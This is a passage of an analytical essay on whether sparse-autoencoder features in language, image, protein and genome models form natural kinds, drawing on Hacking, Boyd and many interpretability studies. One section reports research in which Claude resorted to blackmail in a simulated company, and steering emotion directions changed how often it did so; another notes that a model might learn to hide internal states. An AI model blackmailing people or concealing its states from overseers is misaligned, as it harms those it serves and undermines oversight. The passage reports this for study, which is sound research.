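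Hacking thought that some conditions exist before anyone names them. Autistic children existed before Leo Kanner described infantile autism in 1943. But before about 1950, he argued, no adults understood themselves as high-functioning autistic people or dealt with friends and employers on that basis. He allowed that a rare set of genetic anomalies may cause most autism. The anomalies would then be a fixed target for research, but the way people live with the disability would keep changing.

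### Whether looping rules out natural kinds

In 1999, Hacking contrasted interactive kinds, whose members can react to being classified, with indifferent kinds such as quarks. *The Missing Self in Hacking's Looping Effects* attributes to him the view that mental disorders can't be natural kinds because they loop, meaning that people change in response to being diagnosed. The worry is that what experts learn about today's patients may not support predictions about patients who have grown up with the diagnosis.

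The philosopher Rachel Cooper replied in 2004 that Hacking had not shown this. Members of many natural kinds change in response to their surroundings, and she saw no good reason to treat changes caused by people's ideas differently. Boyd's account of property clusters supports her. In 1985, a diagnosis of multiple personality would have helped predict how many personalities a patient had and what childhood memories she reported. A mechanism kept these properties together, although it consisted largely of therapists' expectations. When those expectations changed, the predictions stopped working, so the category was projectible only within a particular time and place.

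Tsou (2025) argues that some classifications of people support reliable predictions and pick out biological kinds that remain stable despite the feedback. In an earlier article (2007), he used schizophrenia and depression to argue against the idea that the human sciences study "moving targets". Hacking's remarks on autism narrow his disagreement with Tsou. Both accept that a condition may have a stable biological basis, but Hacking would not call that basis autism.

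Tsou also objects that looping is a poor way to separate the human sciences from the natural sciences. By 2006, Hacking had abandoned any such division and rejected both interactive kinds and natural kinds as distinct classes.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi went further in 2010, arguing that interactive kinds also exist outside the human world. Dog breeders, for example, form an idea of a breed and choose which dogs to mate accordingly. The dogs change over the generations, and the breeders may then revise their idea. On Khalidi's account, a kind is interactive if people form a concept of it and, by acting on that concept, change the things it applies to, even if those things are unaware of the concept.

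### Whether a feature can loop

A feature has no awareness of its label, so it can't react to it as Hacking's patients reacted to theirs. By Khalidi's standard, it could still belong to an interactive kind if engineers used the label in a way that changed the feature. The loop would be complete only if that change also led the engineers to revise the label.

Relabelling a feature cannot change it while the network's weights stay fixed. If Bricken and colleagues had called their Arabic feature "Hebrew", it would have responded to exactly the same tokens. A label can change a feature only by influencing further training. Suppose engineers label a feature "desperation" and penalise the model whenever the feature is active. The retrained model might represent some desperate situations along other directions, leaving the original feature active only on, say, talk of debt. The engineers would then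 have to rename it. This would resemble dog breeding, since the new feature would descend from the old one through a series of small changes to the weights.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) warn of a similar risk in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think that training a model not to express negative emotions might teach it to conceal them while leaving the internal representations in place. They also found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant had made "brooding" and "gloomy" directions more active and "playful" ones less so. They did not observe a loop, though, because nobody had aimed that training at the labelled directions.

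Unlike dogs, language models learn from text, which can include descriptions of an earlier model's features. The new model might then learn to behave as described. That would be closer to the case of Hacking's patients, but it is speculation.

In looping, a label changes the thing it describes. A feature can also match a label because engineers built it to match, or because researchers looked only for features that would match. Both of these causes are much easier to demonstrate than looping.

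### Features built from labels

Härle and colleagues, whose Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) gave ordinary SAEs low marks, also proposed a remedy. Härle and colleagues call it a guided SAE. They reserve one feature for each labelled concept, such as toxicity, and leave the rest of the dictionary unsupervised. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = |x̂ − x|² / |x|²

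label loss = −(1/c) Σ [yᵢ ln fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − fᵢ)]

Here x is the network's activity and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. For each of the c labelled concepts, y is 1 if the label applies to the text and 0 if it doesn't, and f is the strength of the feature reserved for that concept, between 0 and 1. If a passage is labelled toxic, a strength of 0.9 for the toxicity feature adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a strength of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

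They trained guided and ordinary SAEs with 24,576 features on the activity of Llama 3 8B. The FMS rose for all three groups of concepts:

| Concept | Ordinary SAE | Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information (average of 24 kinds) | 0.28 | 0.62 |

On average, the best single feature for a concept was 86 per cent accurate in the guided SAEs, compared with 70 per cent in the ordinary ones. Matching one guided feature took 41 features from an ordinary SAE, and more than 750 for some kinds of private information, such as usernames. For each of the 26 concepts, the most informative feature in the guided SAE was the one Härle and colleagues had reserved for it.

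That last result confirms that the training worked, but it is not a discovery about Llama. Härle and colleagues say their method can "enforce the existence, location, and granularity of the desired concept". Llama's weights were the same in both conditions, so the score rose because of the labels, not because Llama had learned anything more. The results do show that Llama's activity contains enough information to tell toxic from non-toxic text fairly well, which a linear probe could also have shown.

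An invented example shows how little a guided feature's success implies about the network's own categories. Suppose a network has one direction for words that start with S and another, at right angles to it, for words with seven letters. Let s and t be 1 when a word has the property and 0 otherwise. Engineers supply labels for the arbitrary category "starts with S or has seven letters". The reserved feature can fit them by computing

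h = 10(s + t) − 5

and converting h to a strength with the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ), which Härle and colleagues also use. The strength is 0.007 for words with neither property, 0.993 for words with one and almost exactly 1 for words with both. The feature would identify the category without error, even if the network never treated it as a category in any of its computations.

A poor result after guidance can be more informative, because the feature didn't fully match the label even though it was trained to. Toxicity improved the least, and its reserved feature was only 78 per cent accurate. Härle and colleagues suspect the category is too broad for one feature, but the labels may also be noisy, or Llama's activity may lack some of the information.

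People who want to control a model have less reason to care where a category came from. Härle and colleagues used the features' directions to make Llama's text less toxic, and scored the results on low toxicity and good writing combined. Llama scored 0.89 without steering, 0.95 with an ordinary SAE and 0.98 with a guided one. If we should judge features by human purposes, a feature made for such a purpose is a good feature. But somebody has to label examples of every concept in advance, which soon becomes impractical as the list of concepts grows.

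### Features trained for a higher score

Training can also reward a high score without using any labelled categories. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, do this with the MonoSemanticity Score of Pach and colleagues, in which an embedding model acts as judge. Their objective is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (1 − average score)

where λ sets how much the score counts and the average covers the features that are active on the current batch of pictures.

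The score compares every pair of pictures, which would make training very slow. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues therefore rewrote it so that the program reads each picture only once. If a is a feature's rescaled activation on a picture and h is the picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, then

score = (|Σah|² − Σa²) / ((Σa)² − Σa²)

For the earlier example of two whales and a cod, this is (4.45 − 2.25) / (6.25 − 2.25), or 0.55, as before. With 65,536 pictures, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

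They trained four types of SAE on three image models: CLIP, the similar SigLIP2, and a vision transformer (ViT) trained with class labels. The figures below are for the type of SAE that best balanced score and reconstruction. Purity is a feature's precision for its best-fitting class, here one of the 1,000 in the ImageNet collection of photographs.

| Image model | Measure | Without MonoLoss | With MonoLoss |
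|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Score | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| ViT | Score | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | Purity | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| SigLIP2 | Purity | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| ViT | Purity | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The SAEs for CLIP and SigLIP2 reconstructed the activity almost as well as before; the variation they accounted for fell by less than one percentage point. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same network activity nearly equally well and still get very different scores. MonoLoss may have found directions that ordinary training had missed, or it may have adapted the features to the embedding model's standard of similarity. We can't tell which from the score, because training used the same standard.

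The rise in purity is better evidence, since MonoLoss never uses the ImageNet classes. Purity rose for all 12 combinations of image model and SAE type, though some gains were tiny. But purity ignores recall, and it can rise just because a feature responds to fewer pictures. In one comparison, a unit was active on 2,837 pictures without MonoLoss, and its counterpart with MonoLoss was active on only 73. Because ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, a unit active on 2,837 of its pictures could have a purity of at most 0.02, however sensible its category, while one active on 73 could reach 0.68. A unit for dogs in general would be penalised for its breadth. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues caution that purity inherits the biases of ImageNet's labels and that their own score depends on the quality of the embedding model.

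Researchers also used MonoLoss to retrain image models directly, which changes the network under study as well as the description of it. At first, the model kept its score high by relying on a particular subset of the pictures. They solved this by adding an extra layer and applying the loss there. One model's accuracy on ImageNet then rose from 80.3 to 80.9 per cent, so training for coherent units did not harm its accuracy. But the retrained model's units can't show how the original model divided up the pictures.

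A measure not used in the training, such as Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky score, would give a fairer test. Switching off the new features and measuring how the image model's output changes would be better still.

### Emotion features found from a list of words

Sofroniew and colleagues did not build emotions into Claude or train its features to match labels. But they began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and found a direction for each word in four steps:

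1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt the emotion. Its instructions were never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.
2. The researchers averaged Claude's internal activity over all the stories for that emotion, starting at the fiftieth token.
3. They subtracted the average for the different emotions.
4. They removed the directions that accounted for half the variation in emotionally neutral text.

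This procedure produces one direction for every word on the list, so there are 171 directions because the list has 171 words. The list has separate entries for "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", but none for any state that lacks an English name. *Gemotions*, a replication on one of Google's Gemma models, used the same 171 words, so it can't show that two models divide emotions in the same way.

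The relationships among the directions are more informative, because the list doesn't determine them. The dimension that explained the most variation (26 per cent) ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the next (15 per cent) ran from calm to intense. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on these dimensions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness (valence) and 0.66 for intensity (arousal). *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports the same two dimensions in emotion features from SAEs.

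Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, and expected that a simple model of word meanings might show a similar structure. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well such a model could recognise emotions. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging these vectors over a story discards word order and involves no language model.

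The Claude stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same instructions. On topics held back for testing, the averaged vectors gave the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for random guessing. Vectors for the 12 emotion words alone, made without any stories, were right 28 to 33 per cent of the time. Banning the word "desperate" from a story doesn't remove words such as "arrest" and "unemployed" that often accompany it. Being able to read an emotion from a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept of the emotion beyond these associations.

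Other tests in the Anthropic study are harder to explain through word associations. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, and the "terrified" direction became more active in Claude's later layers. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't test such cases, where the meaning changes but the wording stays almost the same.

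Some researchers have tried to rely less on emotion words. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) looks for structure in language models' activity without assuming a particular psychological theory. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) criticises treating anger, joy and fear as the basic units, and describes emotions by their valence and arousal instead. It still derives these dimensions from directions for named emotions, so the choice of names affects what it can find.

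### Whether emotions are natural kinds

The words on such lists may be poor categories even for human emotions. In 2006, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued that anger, fear and sadness are not natural kinds. If they were, she reasoned, each should have its own consistent pattern of facial movements, bodily changes and brain activity, and she judged the evidence for such patterns weak. She regards fear as a population of varied instances, much as Darwin regarded a species as a population of varied individuals.

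Carroll Izard and Jaak Panksepp defended the idea of basic emotions in 2007. Panksepp pointed to experiments in which electrical stimulation deep in an animal's brain produced organised emotional behaviour, such as an attack. Izard accepted that thought and culture make most adult emotional experience highly variable, but he considered a small number of basic emotions to be natural kinds. Paul Ekman's list of basic emotions has only six, so even his followers would not expect "smug" and "droopy" to be natural kinds.

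*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites an analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent, specific region for each emotion. This is strong evidence against the idea that every emotion has its own region, but weaker evidence against Panksepp's small, deep circuits, which are hard to pick out on brain scans.

Assumptions about categories can also affect the analysis of brain scans. In 2020, Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues scanned five people while they watched more than 2,000 video clips, and related their brain activity to 34 emotion categories. Westlin, Singh and colleagues, including Barrett, reanalysed the same scans in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025). They objected that the original clustering used only the parts of the brain that the emotion ratings predicted best, and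 fixed the number of clusters at 27 for every participant.

Westlin and colleagues clustered activity from the whole brain and estimated the number of clusters for each person from the data. They found 11 to 14 clusters per person. The clusters differed from person to person but were fairly stable when they repeated the analysis. They had almost no relation to the emotion ratings, with shared information averaging about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

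Their result shows how much the method matters, but it is weaker evidence against emotion categories than it seems. The clusters were also almost unrelated to ratings of what the clips showed, with an average of 0.03. What people see certainly affects their brain activity, so these clusters must mostly reflect something else. Although building an analysis around a category can exaggerate it, an analysis with few assumptions can miss a real category, and an SAE can likewise overlook a variable that the network uses.

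Claude could have a single direction for fear even if human fear has no single pattern in the brain, because people use the word "fear" in fairly regular ways and a model that predicts their writing could learn that regularity. Goldenberg and Gross think this happened, and take the consistency of Claude's fear direction as a sign of a learned meaning, not an emotional process. Sofroniew and colleagues also interpret the directions as representations of emotion concepts, and compare how Claude learned them from language and culture with Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. They go further than Goldenberg and Gross in saying that Claude has "functional emotions", because the directions affect its behaviour.

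### What steering adds

To test for such effects, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and converted its choices to Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They then added an emotion direction to Claude's activations while it read about some of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude liked two activities equally, a 212-point gain for one would lead Claude to choose it about 77 per cent of the time.

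The effects extended to blackmail. Goldenberg and Gross report that Claude used it in 22 per cent of trials in a simulated company. The figure rose to 72 per cent when the researchers turned up the "desperate" direction and suppressed the "calm" one, and fell to zero when they did the reverse.

The researchers' method for finding the directions did not guarantee these results. They averaged Claude's activity over stories about characters facing eviction notices and lost scholarships, and the resulting directions predicted how Claude itself would act in an unrelated situation. A category that predicts something nobody used to define it passes the test suggested by Boyd's account of natural kinds. Goldenberg and Gross object that the directions affect Claude's output only as any other part of the context would, without narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions as fear does in people.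 Their objection is a reason to doubt that Claude has emotions, but not to doubt that the directions matter in its computation.

Steering is less informative about whether the words divide Claude's states correctly. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering on Claude's preferences closely tracked each direction's earlier correlation with those preferences (r = 0.85). A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant could produce much of that pattern. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* finds that emotion directions share a structure that carries over to several kinds of behaviour. Researchers could check this as Chanin and colleagues did with the word "short", by removing the part of the "desperate" direction that reflects valence and arousal and testing whether the remainder still made blackmail more likely. If it didn't, "desperate" would be a convenient name for a position on two broader scales.

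Searching from a list doesn't always work. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would track a speaker's underlying emotion throughout a conversation, even when the speaker was hiding it. On dialogues like those it was trained on, their classifier chose the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, and they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

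Checks like this can rule out a bad candidate, but they can't add one that is missing from the list. If some state with no English name also made Claude more likely to blackmail, a search based on emotion words could easily miss it. Researchers could instead start from the behaviour by training an SAE without emotion labels, finding the features that differ most between trials with and without blackmail, and steering with those features before naming them.

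## Protein and genome features checked against biological databases

Biological databases are among the best taxonomies available for judging features because they are far more detailed than any list of emotion words, experiments support many of their labels, and a protein doesn't change when biologists relabel it. But they have gaps, and their categories for proteins and genes are often coarser than a network's features.

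### Matching features with Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Engineers train a protein language model by hiding some of the amino acids in millions of natural sequences and having the model predict them from the rest. The model receives no information about what any protein does.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, and each SAE had a dictionary of 10,240 features. Their taxonomy was 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that human curators have reviewed. Some concepts apply to single amino acids, such as those that bind a metal, and others to domains, which are long sections of a protein that usually fold and function as a unit.

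A feature counted as a match for a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The second set matters because each layer has more than four million feature-concept pairs, so some would match by chance in any one set.

In their preprint, up to 2,548 SAE features per layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. Up to 46 of the original neurons per layer matched a concept, covering up to 15 concepts. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), gives 2,309 features for what is evidently the same analysis, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. By either count, far more SAE features than neurons matched Swiss-Prot concepts, but fewer than 20 per cent of the features across all layers received a Swiss-Prot label.

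### Features that cover part of a category

These counts depend on how Simon and Zou measured recall. Their feature f/7653 is active on two amino acids in the domain that defines tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the test set, it was active at the same two positions in all 45 of these domains and nowhere else, so its precision was 1. But judging by the reported recall, the domains average about 180 amino acids each, and the feature missed nearly all of these amino acids.

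| How recall is counted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of amino acids caught | 1.00 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| Share of domains caught | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A feature that never makes a false identification can still score poorly on recall counted per amino acid, if it is active on only a small part of each domain. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as detected if the feature was active anywhere inside it, but still measured precision per amino acid.

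This correction is sensible because features can be more specific than the database labels, but it also changes what a match means. A feature for two positions in a tyrosine recombinase gets the same score as a feature for the whole domain would. Ten features could each pick out a different pair of positions and all score 1.00 for the same concept, which helps to explain how thousands of features can match only 143 concepts. In one group of related features, Simon and Zou found three that were active on different parts of the binding site of kinases, another family of enzymes. Matching such a feature to its Swiss-Prot label identifies the site, but not which part of it the feature represents.

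The correction also helps only features that are narrower than a concept; broader ones are still penalised. Three other features matched a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of bacterial proteins, the TonB-dependent receptors. One was specific to that family and had an F1 of 0.998. The other two also responded to barrels in other proteins and scored 0.793 and 0.611. If they responded to every receptor, their precision was about 0.66 and 0.44. They might be excellent features for barrels in general, but these scores wouldn't show it because the list contains only the receptors' barrels.

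Broad features are fairly common. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) compared features from a larger version of ESM-2 with 270 experimentally confirmed motifs, which are short functional patterns. They counted a match when the chance that a feature was more active on an amino acid inside the motif than on one outside it was above 0.9. Of the 114 motifs with a match, 67 matched several features, and of the 146 features with a match, 55 matched several motifs.

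One of these, f27416, matched 17 different motifs. All 17 occur at the same end of the protein chain, the C-terminus, though the feature looks polysemantic under a taxonomy of motifs. It was active in 96 per cent of proteins with a known motif there and in only 39 per cent of proteins chosen at random, so it doesn't simply mark the end of the chain. "Functional pattern at the C-terminus" would describe it fairly well. The random proteins that activate it may have motifs that nobody has recorded, or the feature may respond to something broader.

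Researchers can also change the granularity of features through training. Hou and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss that encourages each feature to be similarly active on nearby amino acids, because motifs often consist of neighbouring ones. The median score of the best feature for each motif rose from 0.80 to 0.88, while the SAE reconstructed the model's activity about as well as before. The improvement came partly from an assumption about motifs built into the training.

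### A control with shuffled weights

Heap and colleagues found that features of randomised language models can get good description scores. Simon and Zou ran a similar control on ESM-2. They shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, passed the same proteins through the shuffled model and trained new SAEs on the resulting activations.

None of the new features matched any of the complex concepts from Swiss-Prot, though hundreds matched single kinds of amino acid. Those matches probably occurred for the same reason as the "record" feature, which is that random weights don't erase the identity of each input. A zinc finger, by contrast, is a small structure that depends on several amino acids at particular distances from one another. To represent it, a network has to combine information from different positions in a specific way, and the shuffled network had lost whatever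 ESM-2 had learned about how to do this.

Simon and Zou tried 20 SAEs per layer on the trained model and only six on the shuffled one. That gave the trained model an advantage, but hardly enough to explain the difference between thousands of matches and none. So a match with a complex Swiss-Prot concept is good evidence that training produced the feature, but a match with an amino acid is not. Researchers can draw this distinction only if their taxonomy includes categories that depend on context.

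The control doesn't show what kind of knowledge the model acquired. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mostly store patterns of amino acids that evolution has preserved together, without learning the physics that makes a protein fold. A feature could match "disulfide bond" perfectly just by recognising the sequences in which such bonds usually occur.

In collagen and similar proteins, every third amino acid is glycine. Simon and Zou compared three features that are active on these repeating glycines with three that are active on glycine in general. They gave the model a short sequence containing one glycine, hid the amino acid three places further on, and turned up each feature only at the visible glycine. The repeat features made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position, while the general features affected only the visible glycine's position.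 Because all six features respond to glycine, scoring them by how exclusively they respond to one amino acid would not separate the two groups, but their effects on the model's predictions do.

### When the database is missing a label

Feature f/939 is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif that helps certain enzymes bind metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the unlabelled protein, the sequence around the active position closely resembled the labelled motifs. Simon and Zou looked this protein up in InterPro, a separate database, and found a Nudix motif listed there.

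The feature therefore appeared wrong because of an omission in Swiss-Prot. The InterPro match shows only that the protein contains the motif somewhere, but the motif is probably at the position where the feature activates, given the resemblance there. Until someone corrects the entry, any score based on Swiss-Prot will count the feature's correct response as a false positive.

Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new research, asked why the protein had no label, whether a standard search for similar sequences would have found the motif, and whether UniProt's automatic annotations already included it. If so, biologists could easily have found the motif without the feature. That would make the feature less useful for annotation, but it would not count against it as a detector of Nudix boxes.

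The two databases may also be less independent than they seem. InterPro identifies most motifs by comparing sequences with known patterns, and ESM-2 also learned from sequences, so neither provides a laboratory measurement of what this protein does. Bulloni and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem in databases of human genetic variants, where earlier computer predictions influenced some of the labels researchers now use to evaluate new programs.

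Some of Simon and Zou's other suggestions have less support. Feature f/9046 responds to amino acids next to the binding sites of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. For most of the proteins that activate it, the database marks no binding sites and has only text suggesting that they belong to this group. Simon and Zou inferred the locations from one protein whose sites were marked, and they say the proposed sites still need validation.

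Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, extended the search for missing labels to more than 20 annotation sources. Some of these are hierarchical, so a feature can match a broad or narrow category. They identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by three-dimensional structure. They also report features that divide domains more finely than existing databases do.

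Adding databases makes it less likely that a good feature will fail for lack of a label. It also makes accidental matches more likely, because each feature has more categories to fit. Silberg and colleagues therefore used structure as a further check. They took unannotated proteins, known only from DNA in environmental samples, and tested whether the regions that activated a feature had similar shapes. The shapes were consistently similar for 615 of 10,240 features, or 6 per cent.

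ESM-2 was trained on sequences, not structures, so this comes close to the test of prediction that Boyd's account of natural kinds suggests. However, proteins with similar sequences usually fold in similar ways, so a feature that recognised only sequence similarity would often pass too. The other 94 per cent are not necessarily incoherent, since a feature may track something that has no consistent shape, such as a flexible region.

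### Features without any label

More than four-fifths of InterPLM's features matched no Swiss-Prot annotation. Missing labels on individual proteins can't explain this, and Swiss-Prot may lack the whole category for many of these features. For example, feature f/8386 responds to a spiral structure built from repeats of six amino acids. Biologists call this a hexapeptide beta helix, but Swiss-Prot has no annotation for it.

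To go beyond the database, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. How well a description predicted activation was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot, with a correlation of 0.11. The lack of a Swiss-Prot label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is incoherent.

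The descriptions are weaker evidence that the features are coherent, because Claude also received the database's information about each new protein. It had to predict a feature's strongest activation in the protein, but not where it occurred. A description with the right protein family could therefore score well even if it was wrong about which pattern in those proteins activated the feature.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on SAE features to predict properties such as whether a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up. Some of the features that helped corresponded to causes that biologists already knew. Others had no known function, and Adams and colleagues treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. That seems right, because a feature that predicts heat resistance could be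 detecting either a stabilising bond or a group of organisms that live in hot springs.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that point to amino acids not previously known to stabilise nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The model was trained to predict melting temperature, so some of its features are expected to correlate with it. Replacing one of those amino acids in the laboratory and measuring the melting temperature again would independently test whether it stabilises the nanobody.

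### Gene labels and causal knowledge

Besides protein models, researchers have used SAEs to study single-cell models, which learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, which had each learned from at least 30 million cells.

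To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and compared them with groups of genes in five databases, such as the genes involved in cell division. A feature counted as annotated if its genes overlapped with at least one group significantly more than expected by chance. By this standard, 52.4 per cent of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0 per cent of scGPT's 24,527 were annotated.

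These percentages are higher than InterPLM's, but the standard is much easier to meet. Suppose a database lists 100 of 20,000 genes for some process. If four of a feature's top 20 genes are on the list, the chance of an overlap at least that large occurring at random is less than one in 300,000. The feature would probably count as annotated, although 16 of its top 20 genes aren't on the list. Its purity among those 20 genes would be 0.2. Such an annotation shows that a feature is related to biology, but not that it represents a single concept.

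Kendiukhov also investigated the features that had no annotation. Between 95 and 98.5 per cent of them shared a module, a group of features that tend to be active together, with annotated features. This is weak evidence that the unlabelled features represent related biology, because each layer had only 6 to 12 modules, which contained between 96 and 99.5 per cent of all features. A feature placed at random would have been just as likely to share a module with an annotated one. Kendiukhov acknowledges this, and adds that features can be active together for statistical reasons unrelated to shared biology. In a separate test, only 2 to 3 per cent of the unlabelled features formed clusters based on the genes that activated them.

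Even when a feature's label is correct, the model may not represent which genes control which. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, whether one controls the other or a third gene controls both. A model can predict gene activity from this pattern alone.

Kendiukhov tested Geneformer for causal knowledge with data from experiments that had suppressed one gene at a time in a line of human cells. Of the 100 suppressed genes analyzed, 48 produce transcription factors, proteins that regulate the activity of other genes. For 92 of the 100, the activity of at least one Geneformer feature changed significantly. If Geneformer represented what each transcription factor controls, the features that changed should have been associated with that factor's known targets. This was true for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

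One possible explanation was that the SAE had been trained on only one type of cell. Kendiukhov trained another on those cells plus cells from several tissues, and 5 of the 48 regulators then showed specific responses. None of the original three was among them, which suggests that many of these successes were due to chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself. The second SAE makes a shortage of cell types an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other problems with the method, since Kendiukhov tried only one relative dictionary size and one level of sparsity. The database of regulators and targets also includes only a fraction of the real relationships, so some correct responses may have looked wrong. And because an average of only 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, a pattern would have been hard to detect. The result is only moderate evidence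 that Geneformer lacks causal knowledge, but it is stronger evidence that a high rate of annotation doesn't establish such knowledge.

This conclusion is compatible with the features having a causal role inside Geneformer. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 annotated features one at a time, the median effect on the model's predictions was 2.36 times as large for genes that fitted the feature's label as for other genes, and for one feature the effect was more than 100 times as large. A similar test on scGPT found no such difference, but its result is hard to interpret because it used placeholder values for gene activity. In Geneformer, at least, the labels are informative about how the model computes its predictions, but Kendiukhov's test there does not show whether those computations follow the causal relationships in a cell.

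### A viral feature in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, who describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it on about nine trillion letters from all the main branches of life, without labels for genes or other elements. They then trained an SAE on one of its layers and looked for features that were unusually active in DNA of a known type.

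One feature, f/19746, is closely associated with prophages. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, and a prophage is phage DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the feature is active on the prophages that biologists have annotated, including a defective one.

It is also active in CRISPR arrays, which bacteria use as a record of past infections. An array consists of a short sequence repeated many times, with the repeats separated by different pieces of DNA called spacers. Bacteria copy spacers from invading DNA, often from phages, and later use them to recognise the same invader.

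A taxonomy with separate entries for prophages and CRISPR arrays would make f/19746 look polysemantic. There are at least three ways to interpret it:

- Two meanings. The feature mixes prophages with something about CRISPR arrays, and the two have no connection in the model.
- Viral origin. The feature stands for DNA that came from a virus, which includes prophages and many spacers.
- Where a spacer would be. In an array, the feature marks the position after a repeat, whatever DNA is there.

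Brixi and colleagues replaced the natural spacers with scrambled sequences, and the feature was still active. It was also active just after the last repeat in an array, where another spacer would come if the array continued.

"Viral origin" can mean two things here, and the scrambling counts against only one. If the feature detected viral sequences, it should have been inactive on a scrambled spacer, which no longer contains the virus's sequence. But the model might instead infer from the surrounding repeats that the DNA at this position probably came from a virus, in which case scrambling would make no difference. The table shows what each interpretation predicts.

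| Interpretation | Prophage | Scrambled spacer | After the last repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises viral sequences | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Marks where a spacer would be | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Infers viral origin from sequence or setting | Active | Active | Active |
| Has two unrelated meanings | Active | Active | Active |
| Observed | Active | Active | Active |

The experiment shows that recognising particular viral sequences can't fully explain the feature's activity in CRISPR arrays. Brixi and colleagues similarly conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences. The position of a spacer can't fully explain the feature's activity either, because the feature is also active in prophages, which don't consist of repeats and spacers.

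The two remaining explanations, that the feature represents inferred viral origin or that it has two unrelated meanings, make the same predictions for all these cases. Viral origin is appealing because it connects the two groups through a real biological process, but people already know about that connection and would have noticed it whether or not the model used it. The feature might also respond to something simpler. Spacers and prophages both interrupt the DNA around them with something hard to predict, so any abrupt change of that kind might activate it. Researchers could test this by inserting a random sequence into an ordinary bacterial gene, with no repeats nearby.

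Intervening on the feature would help to separate the two remaining interpretations. If turning up f/19746 made Evo 2 predict phage genes in ordinary bacterial DNA and phage-like spacers inside a CRISPR array, the feature would have a similar effect in both settings. If it produced phage genes in bacterial DNA but only shifted the predicted position of the next repeat in an array, two meanings would be more plausible.

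Brixi and colleagues also found f/19746 active in regions that geNomad, a standard program for finding viral DNA, had not marked. These regions contained genes often found in prophages, such as genes for integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. This is weaker confirmation than InterPro gave for the Nudix motif, because other kinds of mobile DNA also carry integrase genes. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), refers to representations "associated with" prophage regions. The evidence supports that wording better than it supports calling f/19746 a prophage feature.

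### The same feature in 80 bacterial genomes

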